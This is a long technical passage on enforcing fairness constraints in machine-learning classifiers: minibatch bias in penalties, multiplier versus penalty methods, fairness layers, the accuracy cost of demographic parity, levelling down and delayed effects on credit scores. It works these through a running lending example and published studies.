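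For linear models the condition is a single linear equation in the parameters, so training is easy again. But if the lender measures error by squared loss, it doesn't need to train under the constraint at all. Woodworth and colleagues prove that it can take the best unconstrained linear model and subtract a fixed multiple of

A − R × cov(Y, A)/var(Y)

from each applicant's score, with A and Y measured from their averages. The result is the best linear model that satisfies the condition. The correction uses the applicant's group, so a lender that can't use the group when it decides gains nothing from the shortcut.

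## Enforcing the constraint when data arrive in small batches

Neural networks usually train on minibatches. At each step, the algorithm draws a small random sample of records, often a few dozen, computes the gradient on it and adjusts the parameters. This works well for the ordinary loss because the loss is an average over people, so the errors in estimating it from single batches cancel over many batches. A gap between groups is harder to estimate from so few people, and the usual ways of penalising it turn the estimation error into a systematic bias.

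### The gap in a batch of 32

Suppose our lender had a rule that approved exactly 40% of each group, and drew applicants at random in batches of 32. A typical batch would contain 19 people from group A and 13 from group B. The true gap in selection rates would be zero, but the average gap in a batch, ignoring its direction, would be about 14 percentage points. Roughly three-quarters of the batches would appear to exceed a 5-point tolerance.

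True positive rates are even harder to estimate from a small batch. The average batch has fewer than four creditworthy applicants from group B, so one decision changes the group's measured rate by about 25 percentage points. About 1.7% of batches (0.88³²) have no such applicant, which leaves the rate undefined.

Larger batches reduce the error, but only in proportion to the square root of the batch size. With 1,024 applicants, the fair rule still shows an average gap of about 2.5 points. *fairret* (2023), which presents a set of fairness penalties for neural networks, measured one of them on batches of different sizes. At batch sizes of about 1,024 and above, the average penalty matched the value for all 39,133 test records. In very small batches, where some groups were missing entirely, the penalty was "mostly meaningless". The paper's experiments use batches of 4,096, but a large model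 may not leave enough memory for that many records.

### From noise to bias

If a batch contains both groups, the signed gap (A minus B) is right on average, just as the loss is. The trouble starts when the developer penalises the size of the gap by squaring it or dropping the sign, because errors in opposite directions then add up. With n_A and n_B people in the batch and selection rates s_A and s_B, the squared gap averages

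true gap² + s_A(1 − s_A)/n_A + s_B(1 − s_B)/n_B

For our lender's current model, the true squared gap is 0.048, but the squared gap measured in batches of 32 averages 0.077, so more than a third of the average penalty is noise.

The gradient of this penalty is biased too. Narrowing the gap lowers the total, but so does shrinking the two noise terms, which vanish when everyone in a group gets the same decision. A squared penalty on small batches therefore pushes the model towards giving everyone the same decision, whether or not they are creditworthy. If the penalty uses scores instead of decisions, each noise term is the variance of the group's scores divided by the number of people in the group, and the effect is the same.

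In *Metrizing Fairness*, Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn (2022) proved more generally that a penalty comparing the groups' whole distributions of scores is, on average, at least as large when computed on a sample as the true penalty. If the penalty rises strictly with the distance between the two distributions, it is too large on average whenever they are equal, unless everyone has the same score. In a simulation, a network trained on the biased penalty stopped improving after about 500 records with batches of 4, but was still improving after 4,000 records with batches of 50.

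A squared gap combines products of two people's decisions, some within a group and some across groups. The usual calculation also pairs each person with herself, and those self-pairs create the noise terms. Their correction leaves out the self-pairs, which makes the estimate right on average, provided the batch has at least two people from each group. Suppose a batch has exactly two people from each group, and the lender approves one in each. The usual squared gap is 0 and the corrected one is −0.5. The negative value is needed to offset positive values in other batches.

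Networks trained with the correction on a dataset of 1,413 records reached about the same accuracy and gap at every batch size, while results with the biased penalty varied widely. On Compas, the corrected method scored 0.661 on a summary of the trade-off, close to the 0.666 of a method that uses all the data at every step, and took 10 seconds instead of 38 minutes.

Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021), in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*, avoid the bias by rewriting the penalty. Their penalty measures how strongly decisions depend on the group, but a squared gap g² shows the idea:

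g² = the largest value of 2wg − w² over all numbers w

For a fixed w, each approval in group A adds 2w/600 to the penalty and each approval in group B subtracts 2w/400. The penalty is again a sum over people, so even a batch of one gives the right gradient on average. Training adjusts w alongside the model. Lowy and colleagues prove that their method converges at any batch size. Of the ten earlier methods they list, five came with code for minibatches, and none of those five had such a proof.

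How much the bias matters varies by task. In tests on census incomes with batches of 2 and 8, *Dr. FERMI* (2023) found that its own method and that of Lowy and colleagues, which both use unbiased gradients, performed as well as on the full data, while four others performed worse. But *FairGrad* (2022), which reweights groups using only the current batch, produced fair linear models of face photographs at every batch size tested. The paper still recommends larger batches because their results varied slightly less.

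### Steadier estimates

A Lagrange multiplier on the signed gap also makes the penalty a sum over people, as long as the multiplier stays fixed. But training has to adjust the multiplier according to the measured violation, and if each measurement uses only 32 people, the multiplier will fluctuate.

Stratified sampling fixes the number of people from each group in a batch. Rychener and colleagues do this by drawing from two streams of records, one per group. Every batch then includes every group, but the noise hardly changes. With 16 people from each group, our fair rule would still show an average gap of about 14 points. *FairBatch* (2020) also adjusts the groups' shares of the batch during training. This works much like reweighting the records, except that the weights depend on the current model.

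Running estimates reduce the noise in the measured violation. *Balancing Act* (2023) limits how unevenly groups lose accuracy when a developer removes most of a network's parameters. It stores the results for the most recent members of each group and computes the violation from them. With 400 stored decisions per group, the average apparent gap under our fair rule would fall to about 3 points. The estimate lags somewhat behind the current model because the older results come from earlier versions. The method uses the stored results only to update the multipliers, so the model's own updates remain as noisy as before.

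Developers can also use separate samples for different parts of the calculation. The gradient of a squared violation is twice the violation multiplied by the violation's own gradient. Estimating both factors from the same people biases the product because their errors are related, but using different people for each makes it right on average. For this reason, one algorithm tested by Kliachkin and colleagues draws two samples for the constraint, in addition to one for the loss. Separate sampling also lets a lender measure the gap on equal numbers of people from each group while the loss still reflects the lender's real mix of applicants.

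### Penalty or constraint

Many of these methods add the gap to the loss with a fixed weight. The alternative is to set a limit on the gap and learn the weight during training, as a Lagrange multiplier. Cotter and colleagues prefer limits because a limit keeps its meaning when other limits are added. They also find it easier to check whether training has met a limit.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed weights are the wrong default for any non-negotiable requirement, partly because the right weight may not exist. When our lender's learner could use only four calibrated scores, no weight brought the gap within 5 points. In a purely mathematical example from the paper, the task is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.5, for x between 0 and π/2. The answer is x = π/6, but the penalised version, cos x + c × sin x, is lowest at one end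 of the range for any weight c. With c below 1 it gives π/2, which breaks the limit, and with c above 1 it gives 0, which is far stricter than necessary. Ramirez and colleagues found the right answer for every limit they tried by using a multiplier method, but only after they damped the multiplier's swings.

Even when a suitable penalty weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights across six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average at 54% or less, and the other six pushed it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for a multiplier, and 15 of them hit the target. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 74% for the penalised model closest to the target. They concede that a finer search of weights between 1 and 2.15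 might well have succeeded. The multiplier made each run about 5% slower, but it saves time overall if it avoids even one repeat.

They also argue that penalties weaken accountability. Lowering a penalty's weight to accept a larger gap looks like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit from 5 points to 8 is visible. This argument seems weaker to us, because a lender can write a 5-point tolerance into its policy and apply it to any model, whatever training method it used.

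Ramirez and colleagues accept that penalties suit soft preferences with no clear threshold. They also acknowledge that minibatch noise can keep multipliers from settling, and that a model that meets a limit in training may exceed it on new data, but they reply that penalised training has the same noise and risk. They exempt from their criticism penalties that apply only to the excess over a limit. On batches of 32, most of the apparent excess over 5 points could be noise, so such a penalty might be a worse compromise for our lender than it looks.

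### The census benchmark

Kliachkin and colleagues compared the two approaches on US census data, using a neural network to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Their Oklahoma task has 17,917 people, and 30.8% of the white group and 20.7% of the non-white group earn more than that amount. The network doesn't receive race as an input. The constraint limits the difference between the groups' average losses to 0.005. The researchers chose losses because, unlike rates, losses change gradually with the network's parameters.

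They tested ordinary training, training with a penalty from the fairret library, and four constrained algorithms:

- **Switching Subgradient** estimates the violation at each step. If it is small enough, the step reduces the loss, and otherwise the step reduces the violation.
- **ALM**, the augmented Lagrangian method, combines a multiplier with a squared penalty.
- **SSL-ALM** adds a term to ALM that keeps the parameters close to their recent average.
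- **Stochastic Ghost** picks each step by solving a small approximate version of the constrained problem on several batches of random size.

The table gives averages over ten runs, with the training figure before the test figure. The disparity columns use the benchmark's indices, where 0 means exact parity.

| | Error rate | Disparity in selection rates | Disparity in true and false positive rates |
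|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 18.6%, 20.9% | 0.095, 0.098 | 0.124, 0.155 |
| Penalty | 19.0%, 21.1% | 0.091, 0.091 | 0.128, 0.141 |
| Switching Subgradient | 19.1%, 21.2% | 0.096, 0.103 | 0.139, 0.168 |
| ALM | 21.0%, 24.4% | 0.083, 0.058 | 0.112, 0.114 |
| SSL-ALM | 20.8%, 22.3% | 0.074, 0.083 | 0.091, 0.108 |
| Stochastic Ghost | 23.0%, 23.9% | 0.082, 0.086 | 0.103, 0.123 |

SSL-ALM offers perhaps the best compromise, but most of the disparity in selection rates remains. On test data, ALM has the smallest disparity in selection rates, but its index for sufficiency, the criterion behind predictive parity, rose to 0.221, against 0.061 for ordinary training. Switching Subgradient satisfied its constraint on average losses better than any other algorithm, yet its disparities in rates were no smaller than those of ordinary training. Equal average losses do not guarantee equal rates,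 so a lender that needs equal rates has to measure them.

The Virginia task divides people into five groups by marital status, and each group's average loss must stay within 0.05 of the average across groups. Ordinary training broke the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. Penalised training met every limit on the training data but eventually broke the one for divorced people on test data. The three constrained algorithms tested on this task stayed within the limits. Kliachkin and colleagues describe the penalised and constrained methods as otherwise comparable, so the constrained methods' advantage here is that they met one more of the five limits.

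The tuning results partly support Ramirez and colleagues. On the Oklahoma validation data, raising the penalty weight from 2 to 3 to 4 increased the loss from 0.42 to 0.54 to 0.68, close to the loss of about 0.7 for an untrained network. SSL-ALM stayed between 0.42 and 0.46 at nearly all settings. But Switching Subgradient was also sensitive to the constraint's step size, and doubling it from one setting raised the loss from 0.47 to 0.63. A penalty weight of 1 gave a loss of 0.41 with an average violation of 0.010, which is not obviously worse than the 0.45 and 0.007 of the chosen SSL-ALM setting.

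According to Kliachkin and colleagues, no existing algorithm has a guarantee for the general problem. Most of the proofs they review assume that the developer can compute the constraint exactly instead of estimating it from samples. Only three of the algorithms that allow for sampling can handle an upper limit, and their proofs require the functions to meet conditions that neural networks may not satisfy. The convergence proof of Lowy and colleagues doesn't provide the missing guarantee, because it covers a penalty with a fixed weight, which doesn't ensure a gap of any particular size.

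### A layer that adjusts each batch

Troxell, Roemer and Montúfar (2026), in *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning*, build the limit into the network itself. Their "fairness layer" comes last. It takes the scores z for a batch and replaces them with the closest scores p that meet the limit:

minimise (p₁ − z₁)² + (p₂ − z₂)² + … subject to |average p in A − average p in B| ≤ ε

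With two groups, the solution shifts every score in a group by the same amount. Our lender's average scores are 0.50 in group A and 0.30 in group B. If the lender treated all 1,000 applicants as one batch with ε = 0.05, the layer would have to remove 0.15 of the 0.20 gap. It would lower each score in group A by 0.06 and raise each score in group B by 0.09. The smaller group's scores move further because shifting them by a given amount adds less to the total change.

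A lender could make the same adjustment to a finished model, but here the network trains with the layer in place, so the gradient passes through the adjustment. When the limit binds, the layer zeroes the part of the gradient that would widen or narrow the gap and leaves the rest unchanged. Raising group A's scores relative to group B's can't reduce the training loss, because the layer would cancel the change. Training can still improve how the scores rank people within each group.

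Meeting the limit in every batch doesn't guarantee it for everyone together, because a batch with many people from group A counts for more in that group's overall average. Troxell and colleagues prove that the pooled gap is at most

ε + Δ × R × (1/p̄ + 1/(1 − p̄))

Here p̄ is one group's overall share, Δ is the largest difference between p̄ and that group's share in any batch, and R is the largest absolute group average in any batch. For our lender, p̄ is 0.6 and the bracket is about 4.2. If one batch of 32 has 16 people from group A, Δ is 0.1. With R at 0.5, the bound is 26 points, which is worse than the 20-point gap in average scores before any adjustment. With stratified batches, Δ is zero and the bound is the 5 points the lender asked for.

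A lender that decides on applications as they arrive can't stratify them. For small batches, Troxell and colleagues therefore replace the strict limit with a penalty on the gap, weighted by λ. The layer minimises the total squared change in scores plus λ × batch size × gap. After each batch, λ rises if the gap exceeded ε and falls if it was smaller, in steps that shrink over time. The gap in a single batch may exceed ε, but the average gap across batches, weighted by batch size, ends up at or below ε.

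### Results on loans, wages and images

The loan experiment uses 2,102 applications from US small businesses. The network predicts default, and its average raw scores must be nearly equal for rural and other businesses, and for new and established ones. Over 25 random splits of the data, training with the layer gave an AUC that was on average 1.46% higher than applying the same adjustment after ordinary training. A network trained with a heavy penalty put every business in the same class, and its AUC was about 45% lower. Troxell and colleagues had looked for a milder penalty weight, but small increases tended to make the network predict default for every business or for none. The comparison is therefore with an extreme penalty, though the failed search supports Ramirez and colleagues' point about tuning.

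In the wage experiment, a company predicts the hourly pay of 1,200 employees and flags those who earn less than predicted. Ten limits require the average prediction error to be almost zero inside and outside five groups, such as women and people over 50. The layer met all ten with a squared error of 0.0834. Adjusting the predictions afterwards also met all ten, with an error of 0.0838, but lowered the predictions for 319 people. A penalty met all ten only at a weight of 100, with an error of 0.0933. Troxell and colleagues criticize the later adjustment because these reductions make the process less transparent. This comparison seems to favor the layer unfairly, because the layer also changes the network's raw outputs but leaves no separate prediction to compare them with. The limits use each person's actual wage, so a company couldn't apply them to people whose pay it doesn't know.

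The image experiments cover detecting smiles in more than 200,000 photographs and classifying people in another 100,000 as over or under 30. The table gives accuracy for five network designs.

| | Smiling: layer | Adjusted afterwards | Penalty | Age: layer | Adjusted afterwards | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 91.8% | 88.8% | 50.1% | 80.8% | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 91.5% | 89.3% | 50.1% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 55.1% |
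| ViT-B/16 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 50.1% | 77.5% | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 90.4% | 88.5% | 50.0% | 76.2% | 74.8% | 55.0% |
| Small network trained from scratch | 81.4% | 80.9% | 50.1% | 67.3% | 67.0% | 55.0% |

The penalised networks did little or no better than guessing. Part of the reason is that the tolerance was very tight, at 0.001 for smiles and 0.0001 for age. When Troxell and colleagues made both ten times looser, the penalised ResNet-18 reached 70.5% on smiles, though most of the others barely improved. Minibatch bias may also have contributed. The penalty squares the gaps between average scores in each batch, and we saw that the noise in such a penalty is smallest when everyone gets the same score. With a very large penalty weight, this bias could be enough to cause the near-chance results, but the experiments don't test this.

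### Limits of the layer

The layer constrains average scores rather than the lender's decisions. In our example, it lowers group A's scores from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.74 and 0.14, and raises group B's from 0.75 and 0.125 to 0.84 and 0.215. With a cut-off of 0.5, no decision changes, so the gap in selection rates is still 22 percentage points. Troxell and colleagues use averages because constraining decisions directly would make the layer's problem non-convex. The average may be exactly what matters for predicted wages, but for approvals it is another surrogate for the selection rate.

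The guarantee for small batches holds only in the long run. The bound on the excess over ε shrinks with the fourth root of the number of batches, so cutting the bound to a tenth requires 10,000 times as many batches. Gaps in opposite directions also don't cancel, which makes the target stricter than it looks. Even if our lender's groups had equal average scores and the spread of scores stayed the same, batches of 32 would show an average gap of about 8 points, and the layer would keep altering scores that needed no correction.

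Small batches also reduce accuracy. On the age task, ResNet-18 was right 76.9% of the time with batches of 256 but 59.4% with batches of 14. The task has 14 groups, so each batch of 14 held one person per group, and requiring equal group averages meant giving all 14 people practically the same score. Using a strict limit instead of penalizing violations changed accuracy by less than 2 points.

An applicant's score depends on who else is in her batch. Suppose someone in group B has a raw score of 0.45. The lender refuses her if her batch already meets the limit. But if the batch has 19 people from group A, 13 from group B and a gap of 25 points, the strict version of the layer adds 0.12 to her score and she gets the loan. The lender needs to know every applicant's group to make this adjustment. In effect, it sets a separate cut-off for each group and recalculates both for each batch, which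 carries the legal risks of any group-specific threshold.

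## Estimating what the constraint costs in accuracy

Some of the accuracy lost under a constraint comes from the method and can be recovered with a better algorithm, but the rest comes from differences between the groups and is unavoidable. The unavoidable loss is easiest to see in the case of a lender that predicts every outcome correctly.

### What a perfect predictor loses

This lender approves the 300 people in group A and the 120 in group B who would repay, so its selection rates are 50% and 30%. To equalize them it has to make mistakes on purpose. Approving a defaulter in group B narrows the gap by 1/400, while refusing a good borrower in group A narrows it by only 1/600. The lender therefore makes the fewest mistakes by approving 0.20 × 400 = 80 defaulters in group B, which lowers its accuracy from 100% to 92%. Kamiran and Calders prove the general formula:

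lowest possible loss of accuracy = smaller group's share × reduction in the gap

With a tolerance of 5 points, the loss is 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06, or 60 mistakes per 1,000 applicants. The loss is larger if the lender must keep its total approvals at 420, because each extra approval in group B then requires a refusal in group A. Each pair of changes narrows the gap by 1/400 + 1/600 = 1/240, so full parity takes 48 pairs, or 96 mistakes.

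Counting mistakes equally ignores differences in their cost, which can change who gets loans. If a default costs six times what a repaid loan earns, 80 bad loans cost as much as 480 good ones earn. Refusing 120 good borrowers in group A instead would forgo only the earnings on those 120 loans. A lender that cares about profit would therefore refuse those borrowers, and nobody in group B would gain a loan.

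A perfect predictor already satisfies equalized odds, so the constraint doesn't reduce its accuracy. Our lender's predictor is imperfect, and the adjustment we worked out earlier lowered its accuracy from 81.6% to 78.0%. Better prediction can eliminate this loss, but under demographic parity even a perfect predictor would lose accuracy as long as the base rates differ.

Kamiran and Calders multiply their formula by (2 × accuracy − 1) when the model is imperfect and the lender picks at random which decisions to reverse. Our lender starts with a gap of 22 points, so the expected loss is 0.632 × 0.4 × 0.22, or about 56 mistakes. This assumes that the model is as accurate for the people whose decisions change as for everyone else. But it is right about 87.5% of the people it refuses in group B, so approving 88 of them corrects 11 mistakes and makes 77 new ones. The actual loss is therefore 66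 mistakes, and accuracy falls to 75.0%.

The same formula gives a loss of zero for a model that is right half the time, so a small loss from the fairness constraint can mean that the model had little accuracy to lose.

### How the features determine the cost

Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, work out the cost for any set of features. Let p be the probability that an applicant will repay, given her features, and let q be the probability that she belongs to group A. Without a constraint, the most accurate rule approves everyone with p above 1/2. Under demographic parity, for our lender's mix of groups, the best rule approves her if

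p > 1/2 + λ × (q − 0.6)

where 0.6 is group A's share of applicants and λ rises as the tolerance gets tighter. Someone whose features suggest group A faces a higher cut-off, and someone whose features suggest group B faces a lower one.

Each decision that the constraint reverses adds |2p − 1| expected mistakes, where p is the person's probability of repaying. Reversing the decision about someone with a 55% chance of repaying adds 0.1, and for someone with a 95% chance it adds 0.9. The total number of expected mistakes the constraint adds is the sum of these amounts over everyone whose decision changes.

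If the features contain no information about the group, q is 0.6 for everybody, no cut-off moves and parity does not reduce accuracy. The loss is also small if the features that reveal the group are not the ones that predict repayment. It is larger when the same feature does both. In one of Menon and Williamson's examples, a single number x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, determines both repayment and group. People repay if x is above 0 and belong to the first group if x is above t. With t at 0, the whole first group repays and nobody in the second does, so parity forces an otherwise perfect predictor to be wrong about half of all people. With t at 0.5, a third of the second group repays as well, and parity makes about 17% of decisions wrong.

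Celis and colleagues prove a similar result, in which the increase in error depends on how closely the predicted outcome aligns with a quantity derived from the protected attribute. A lender can apply this before choosing a method by training one model to predict repayment and another to predict the group, then counting how many applicants near the cut-off have features that strongly suggest either group.

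### Drawing the trade-off frontier

The trade-off frontier is the highest accuracy attainable at each size of gap. Sakata and Fukuchi define it as the set of results that no other classifier beats, meaning none has a smaller gap with at least the same accuracy, or higher accuracy with no larger gap. To estimate it, a lender picks a series of tolerances, finds the most accurate rule it can at each one, and measures accuracy and the gap on records it used for neither training nor tuning. It then drops any result that another result beats. This takes little computation with Menon and Williamson's rule, because the lender can keep the same two models and change only λ.

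Suppose our lender gets finer, calibrated scores for the 288 people it refuses in group B. Of these, 40 score 0.45, 60 score 0.20 and 188 score about 0.03. The table compares three lenders that narrow the gap by approving more people in group B.

| Gap in selection rates | Perfect predictor | Present scores | Finer scores in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 81.6% | 81.6% |
| 12 points | 96.8% | 78.6% | 81.2% |
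| 5 points | 94.0% | 76.5% | 79.5% |
| 0 points | 92.0% | 75.0% | 78.3% |

With finer scores, the first 10 points of narrowing lower accuracy by 0.4 points and the remaining 12 lower it by 2.9. The lender starts with the applicants it is least sure about and moves on to those it is surer about. Menon and Williamson prove that the frontier always has this shape when the constraint limits a difference in rates. Their proof doesn't cover ratios, such as the one in the four-fifths rule. Kamiran and Calders saw the same advantage from scores in census income data, with a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour model and a naive Bayes classifier.

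Comparisons between methods can be badly misleading if they don't hold the scores and the tolerance fixed, the two faults that Cruz and Hardt's experiment corrected. For example, a paper might report 81.2% accuracy for a new method with finer scores and a 12-point gap, against 75.0% for an old method with the present scores and no gap. Of the 6.2-point difference, 3.3 points come from the finer scores and 2.9 from the looser tolerance, so none comes from the method itself.

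Chance can also distort a frontier drawn from one split of the data. With 1,000 test applicants, the standard error is about 1.2 points for our lender's accuracy and about 3 points for its gap. If a researcher tries dozens of settings on one test set and keeps only the outermost results, some will be there by luck, and the curve will look better than anything the lender achieves later. The remedy is to choose settings on validation data, repeat the experiment on several splits and show how much the results vary.

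### The dispute over whether the trade-off is real

The mathematical case for a trade-off is hard to fault. A constraint removes some classifiers from consideration, and the best remaining classifier can't be more accurate than the best overall. Accuracy along Menon and Williamson's frontier therefore never improves as the constraint gets stricter. People who deny the trade-off mostly accept this but question what accuracy measures, or whether real models come close enough to the optimum for the theorem to matter.

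The most serious doubt is about the outcome labels. According to *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), some researchers attribute the trade-off to differences in qualifications, while others, including Wick and colleagues (2019) and Dutta and colleagues (2020), attribute it to labels biased against the disadvantaged group.

In our example, suppose 200 people in group B would repay, the same share as in group A, but 80 of them are wrongly recorded as defaulters. The recorded base rates are then 50% and 30%. A rule that approves exactly the people who would repay satisfies parity but scores 92% against the records. Copying the records scores 100% but refuses those 80 creditworthy people. The whole unavoidable loss derived above would come from errors in the records.

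Even so, parity determines only how many more people the lender approves. If the lender picked 80 at random from the 280 recorded defaulters, only about 23 would really repay.

Whether the labels are biased depends on how people produced them, which the frontier doesn't show. Kamiran and Calders give the example of an employment bureau that counts a match as successful if the company hires the applicant. If companies favoured white men for senior posts, the labels reflect that preference. Loan repayment records are harder to dispute, but a lender has them only for people it approved. Kamiran and Calders still measure accuracy against the recorded labels, because any alternative means guessing which labels are wrong. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a lender with good evidence of bias in its records shouldn't treat the measured drop in accuracy as a real loss.

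A constraint may also help a model generalize, by steering it away from patterns that hold only in the training data. There is little evidence for this. On Compas, one of Cotter and colleagues' constrained models had a very slightly lower test error than the unconstrained one. Some of the best scores in Cruz and Hardt's comparison came from models trained with a fairness method, but the extra computation may explain that.

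Applied studies offer better evidence that the loss of accuracy can be small. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) examined four programmes that can help only a limited number of people or places. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani had worked with the agencies in three of them and used public data for the other.

| Programme | What the model selects | Groups compared |
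|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail, for mental health outreach | White and non-white people |
| San Jose, California | Apartment buildings likely to have serious safety violations, for inspection | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| El Salvador's education ministry | 10,000 students likely to drop out, for support | Students too old for their grade and others |
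| DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site | 1,000 classroom requests likely to go unfunded, for assistance | Schools with more and less poverty |

Rodolfa and colleagues wanted equal true positive rates, so that people who needed help had the same chance of getting it whatever their group. Before any adjustment, the rate was 50% higher for white people in the Kansas data, and the disparity in El Salvador was as large as 250%. They trained models on past records, set a separate cut-off for each group on a later cohort, and tested the result on an even later cohort. They kept the total number selected fixed.

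The adjustment removed most of the disparity. Precision among those selected changed by no more than 1 percentage point in any programme, and none of these changes was statistically significant. In a first experiment, which tested a wide range of models on the Kansas data, the average change was −0.06 points. These tests used historical records, so they measure who would have been on the adjusted lists, but not what happens to people after a programme uses the lists.

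In theory, accuracy should fall only slightly under these conditions, because equalizing the rates with a fixed number of places means swapping people near the cut-off, who have similar risks. If 50 of the 500 places in Kansas went to people with a 50% chance of returning to jail instead of people with a 55% chance, precision would fall by half a percentage point. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that accuracy could fall more where resources are less scarce or where the model predicts much worse for one group.

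Our lender has no fixed number of loans, and under demographic parity it also has to overcome a difference in base rates. Stricter requirements can reduce accuracy substantially. Jiang and Dobriban (2025) lost 7 to 10 points of accuracy when they limited several gaps at once. The Kansas result shows that a lender should measure the loss before assuming it is large, but it is weak evidence about a different criterion in a different setting.

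### Who bears the cost

An average loss of accuracy doesn't show which people received worse decisions. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) object in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that developers often reach equality by "levelling down", making the better-off group worse off without helping anyone else.

Their main example is a system that screens for lung cancer risk and misses future cases at a higher rate among Black patients than among white patients. The developer can first relabel Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains when further relabelling would cause too many false alarms, the developer can still close it by relabelling some white patients as low risk. This last step makes the two rates equal by missing more cancers in white patients, and it doesn't help any Black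 patient.

A method can satisfy a parity constraint by lowering one group's rate, or every group's, because any shared rate will do. A method that maximizes accuracy under the constraint will usually change the least certain decisions in both groups, raising one group's rate and lowering the other's. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran tutorial code from two popular toolkits. With Fairlearn's version of the reductions algorithm on census incomes, equalizing selection rates or true positive rates lowered men's rates, and equalizing true negative rates lowered women's. Reweighting the German credit data with IBM's toolkit raised women's results and lowered men's. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most methods in computer vision narrowed the gap between groups by lowering the average true positive rate in every group. Researchers usually report only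 the gap, which conceals such losses.

Those toolkit runs are milder than the cancer example because the disadvantaged group did gain. Our lender's way of reaching equal opportunity that loses the least accuracy is a purer case, because it only takes loans away from group A. The lender could instead raise group B's true positive rate to 80% by approving more people in that group.

| Way to equalize true positive rates | Decisions changed | Overall accuracy |
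|---|---|---|
| Lower group A to 70% | About 38 people lose a loan, 30 of whom would repay | 79.4% |
| Raise group B to 80%, present scores | 96 people gain a loan, 12 of whom would repay | 74.4% |
| Raise group B to 80%, finer scores | About 27 people gain a loan, 12 of whom would repay | 81.3% |

With the present scores, levelling up helps 12 creditworthy people in group B but gives 84 others a loan they can't repay, so it is hard to recommend. With the finer scores, levelling up reduces accuracy less than levelling down does. Mittelstadt and colleagues call the harm of levelling down avoidable, and here that depends on whether the lender can get better information about group B.

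They propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. The lender would require a true positive rate of at least 80% in every group. Group A meets this already, and lowering its rate would break the limit. A minimum rate also suits the training methods described earlier, since each limit involves a single average. But someone has to choose the minimum, and two groups can both exceed it and still have very different rates. A lender that meets the minimum could therefore still face a disparate impact claim.

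Another option is to improve the result for the worst-off group, an idea associated with the philosopher John Rawls. Valdrighi and colleagues compared this with equality in a simulation based on American credit scores. As they put more weight on equal rejection rates, the cut-off for white applicants rose from about 600 to 700. When they minimised the higher of the two rejection rates instead, that cut-off stayed close to 600. Both approaches lowered the cut-off for Black applicants.

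Levelling down has defenders in some circumstances. If a college has a fixed number of places, one group can gain only if another loses, and Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that removing an unfair advantage may then be justified. They also describe how Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licences while a court considered whether same-sex couples could marry. This made everyone worse off for a time, but it was part of an effort to extend marriage to more people. Jackson, Mississippi, also treated everyone alike when it closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them, and the Supreme Court allowed the closure in 1971. A lender that levels down would need a reason more like Benton County's, because reporting a smaller disparity doesn't justify making people worse off.

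### Effects over time

The calculations so far treat approval as a benefit, but a borrower who can't repay may end up worse off. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models how one round of lending changes credit scores. In the model, a borrower's score rises by 75 points if she repays and falls by 150 if she defaults, while a refused applicant's score stays the same. A loan therefore raises the borrower's expected score only if her chance of repaying is above two-thirds.

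A bank usually requires a higher chance of repayment. If a default costs it four times what a repaid loan earns, it breaks even at 80%, so it refuses people with chances between 67% and 80%, who would benefit on average. A constraint that leads the bank to approve some of them helps the group, but one that pushes the cut-off well below 67% lowers the group's average score.

Liu and colleagues applied the model to the American credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had examined. When a default lost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, demographic parity lowered the average score of Black applicants, while equal opportunity left them about as well off as the bank's unconstrained policy did. When a default lost ten times as much, neither constraint lowered their average score. The bank then lends more cautiously to everyone, so matching the rates between groups requires fewer risky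 loans.

Our lender's present approvals in group B would raise the group's average score by about 5 points (84 repayments and 28 defaults, averaged over 400 people). But if the lender reached parity by approving 88 more people at random from those it refused, the average would fall by about 22 points.

The model leaves out some harms of refusal, such as losing an opportunity that someone can't pay for without the loan. Liu and colleagues also find that parity is less likely to cause a decline if the bank underestimates how well the disadvantaged group repays, so the effect of parity depends partly on the quality of the records. They suggest choosing loans directly for their effect on borrowers, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) similarly puts the constraint on a measure of the later effect. Both approaches require knowing how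 a decision later affects the person, which may be harder for a lender to learn than whether she repays.

Valdrighi and colleagues reach a more hopeful result with a version of the same model. They ask whether a policy that looks best on past data still looks best once applicants return with changed scores. Lending to an applicant at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average. If she repays, her score rises and she becomes a profitable customer next time, and if she defaults, the lender can refuse her in future. Lending slightly below the break-even point can therefore pay for itself.

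One simulation of 500,000 applicants gave increasing weight to the worst-off group, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a default costing five times what a repaid loan earned. When repayment raised a score by 75 points and the weight was below about 0.19, a higher weight would have given the lender a lower loss and Black applicants a lower rejection rate. The cut-off for Black applicants fell from about 655 to 580. When repayment raised a score by 150 points, the threshold for the weight was 0.27 and the cut-off fell to 550.

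The result covers only small fairness weights, so it doesn't show that a lender could reach full parity without a loss. It also depends on how the lender pursues fairness. When Valdrighi and colleagues gave weight to equal rejection rates instead, the lender did best with no weight on fairness, because it lost too much by refusing good white applicants. And a lender would gain only if the borrowers it had helped came back to it rather than going to a competitor.

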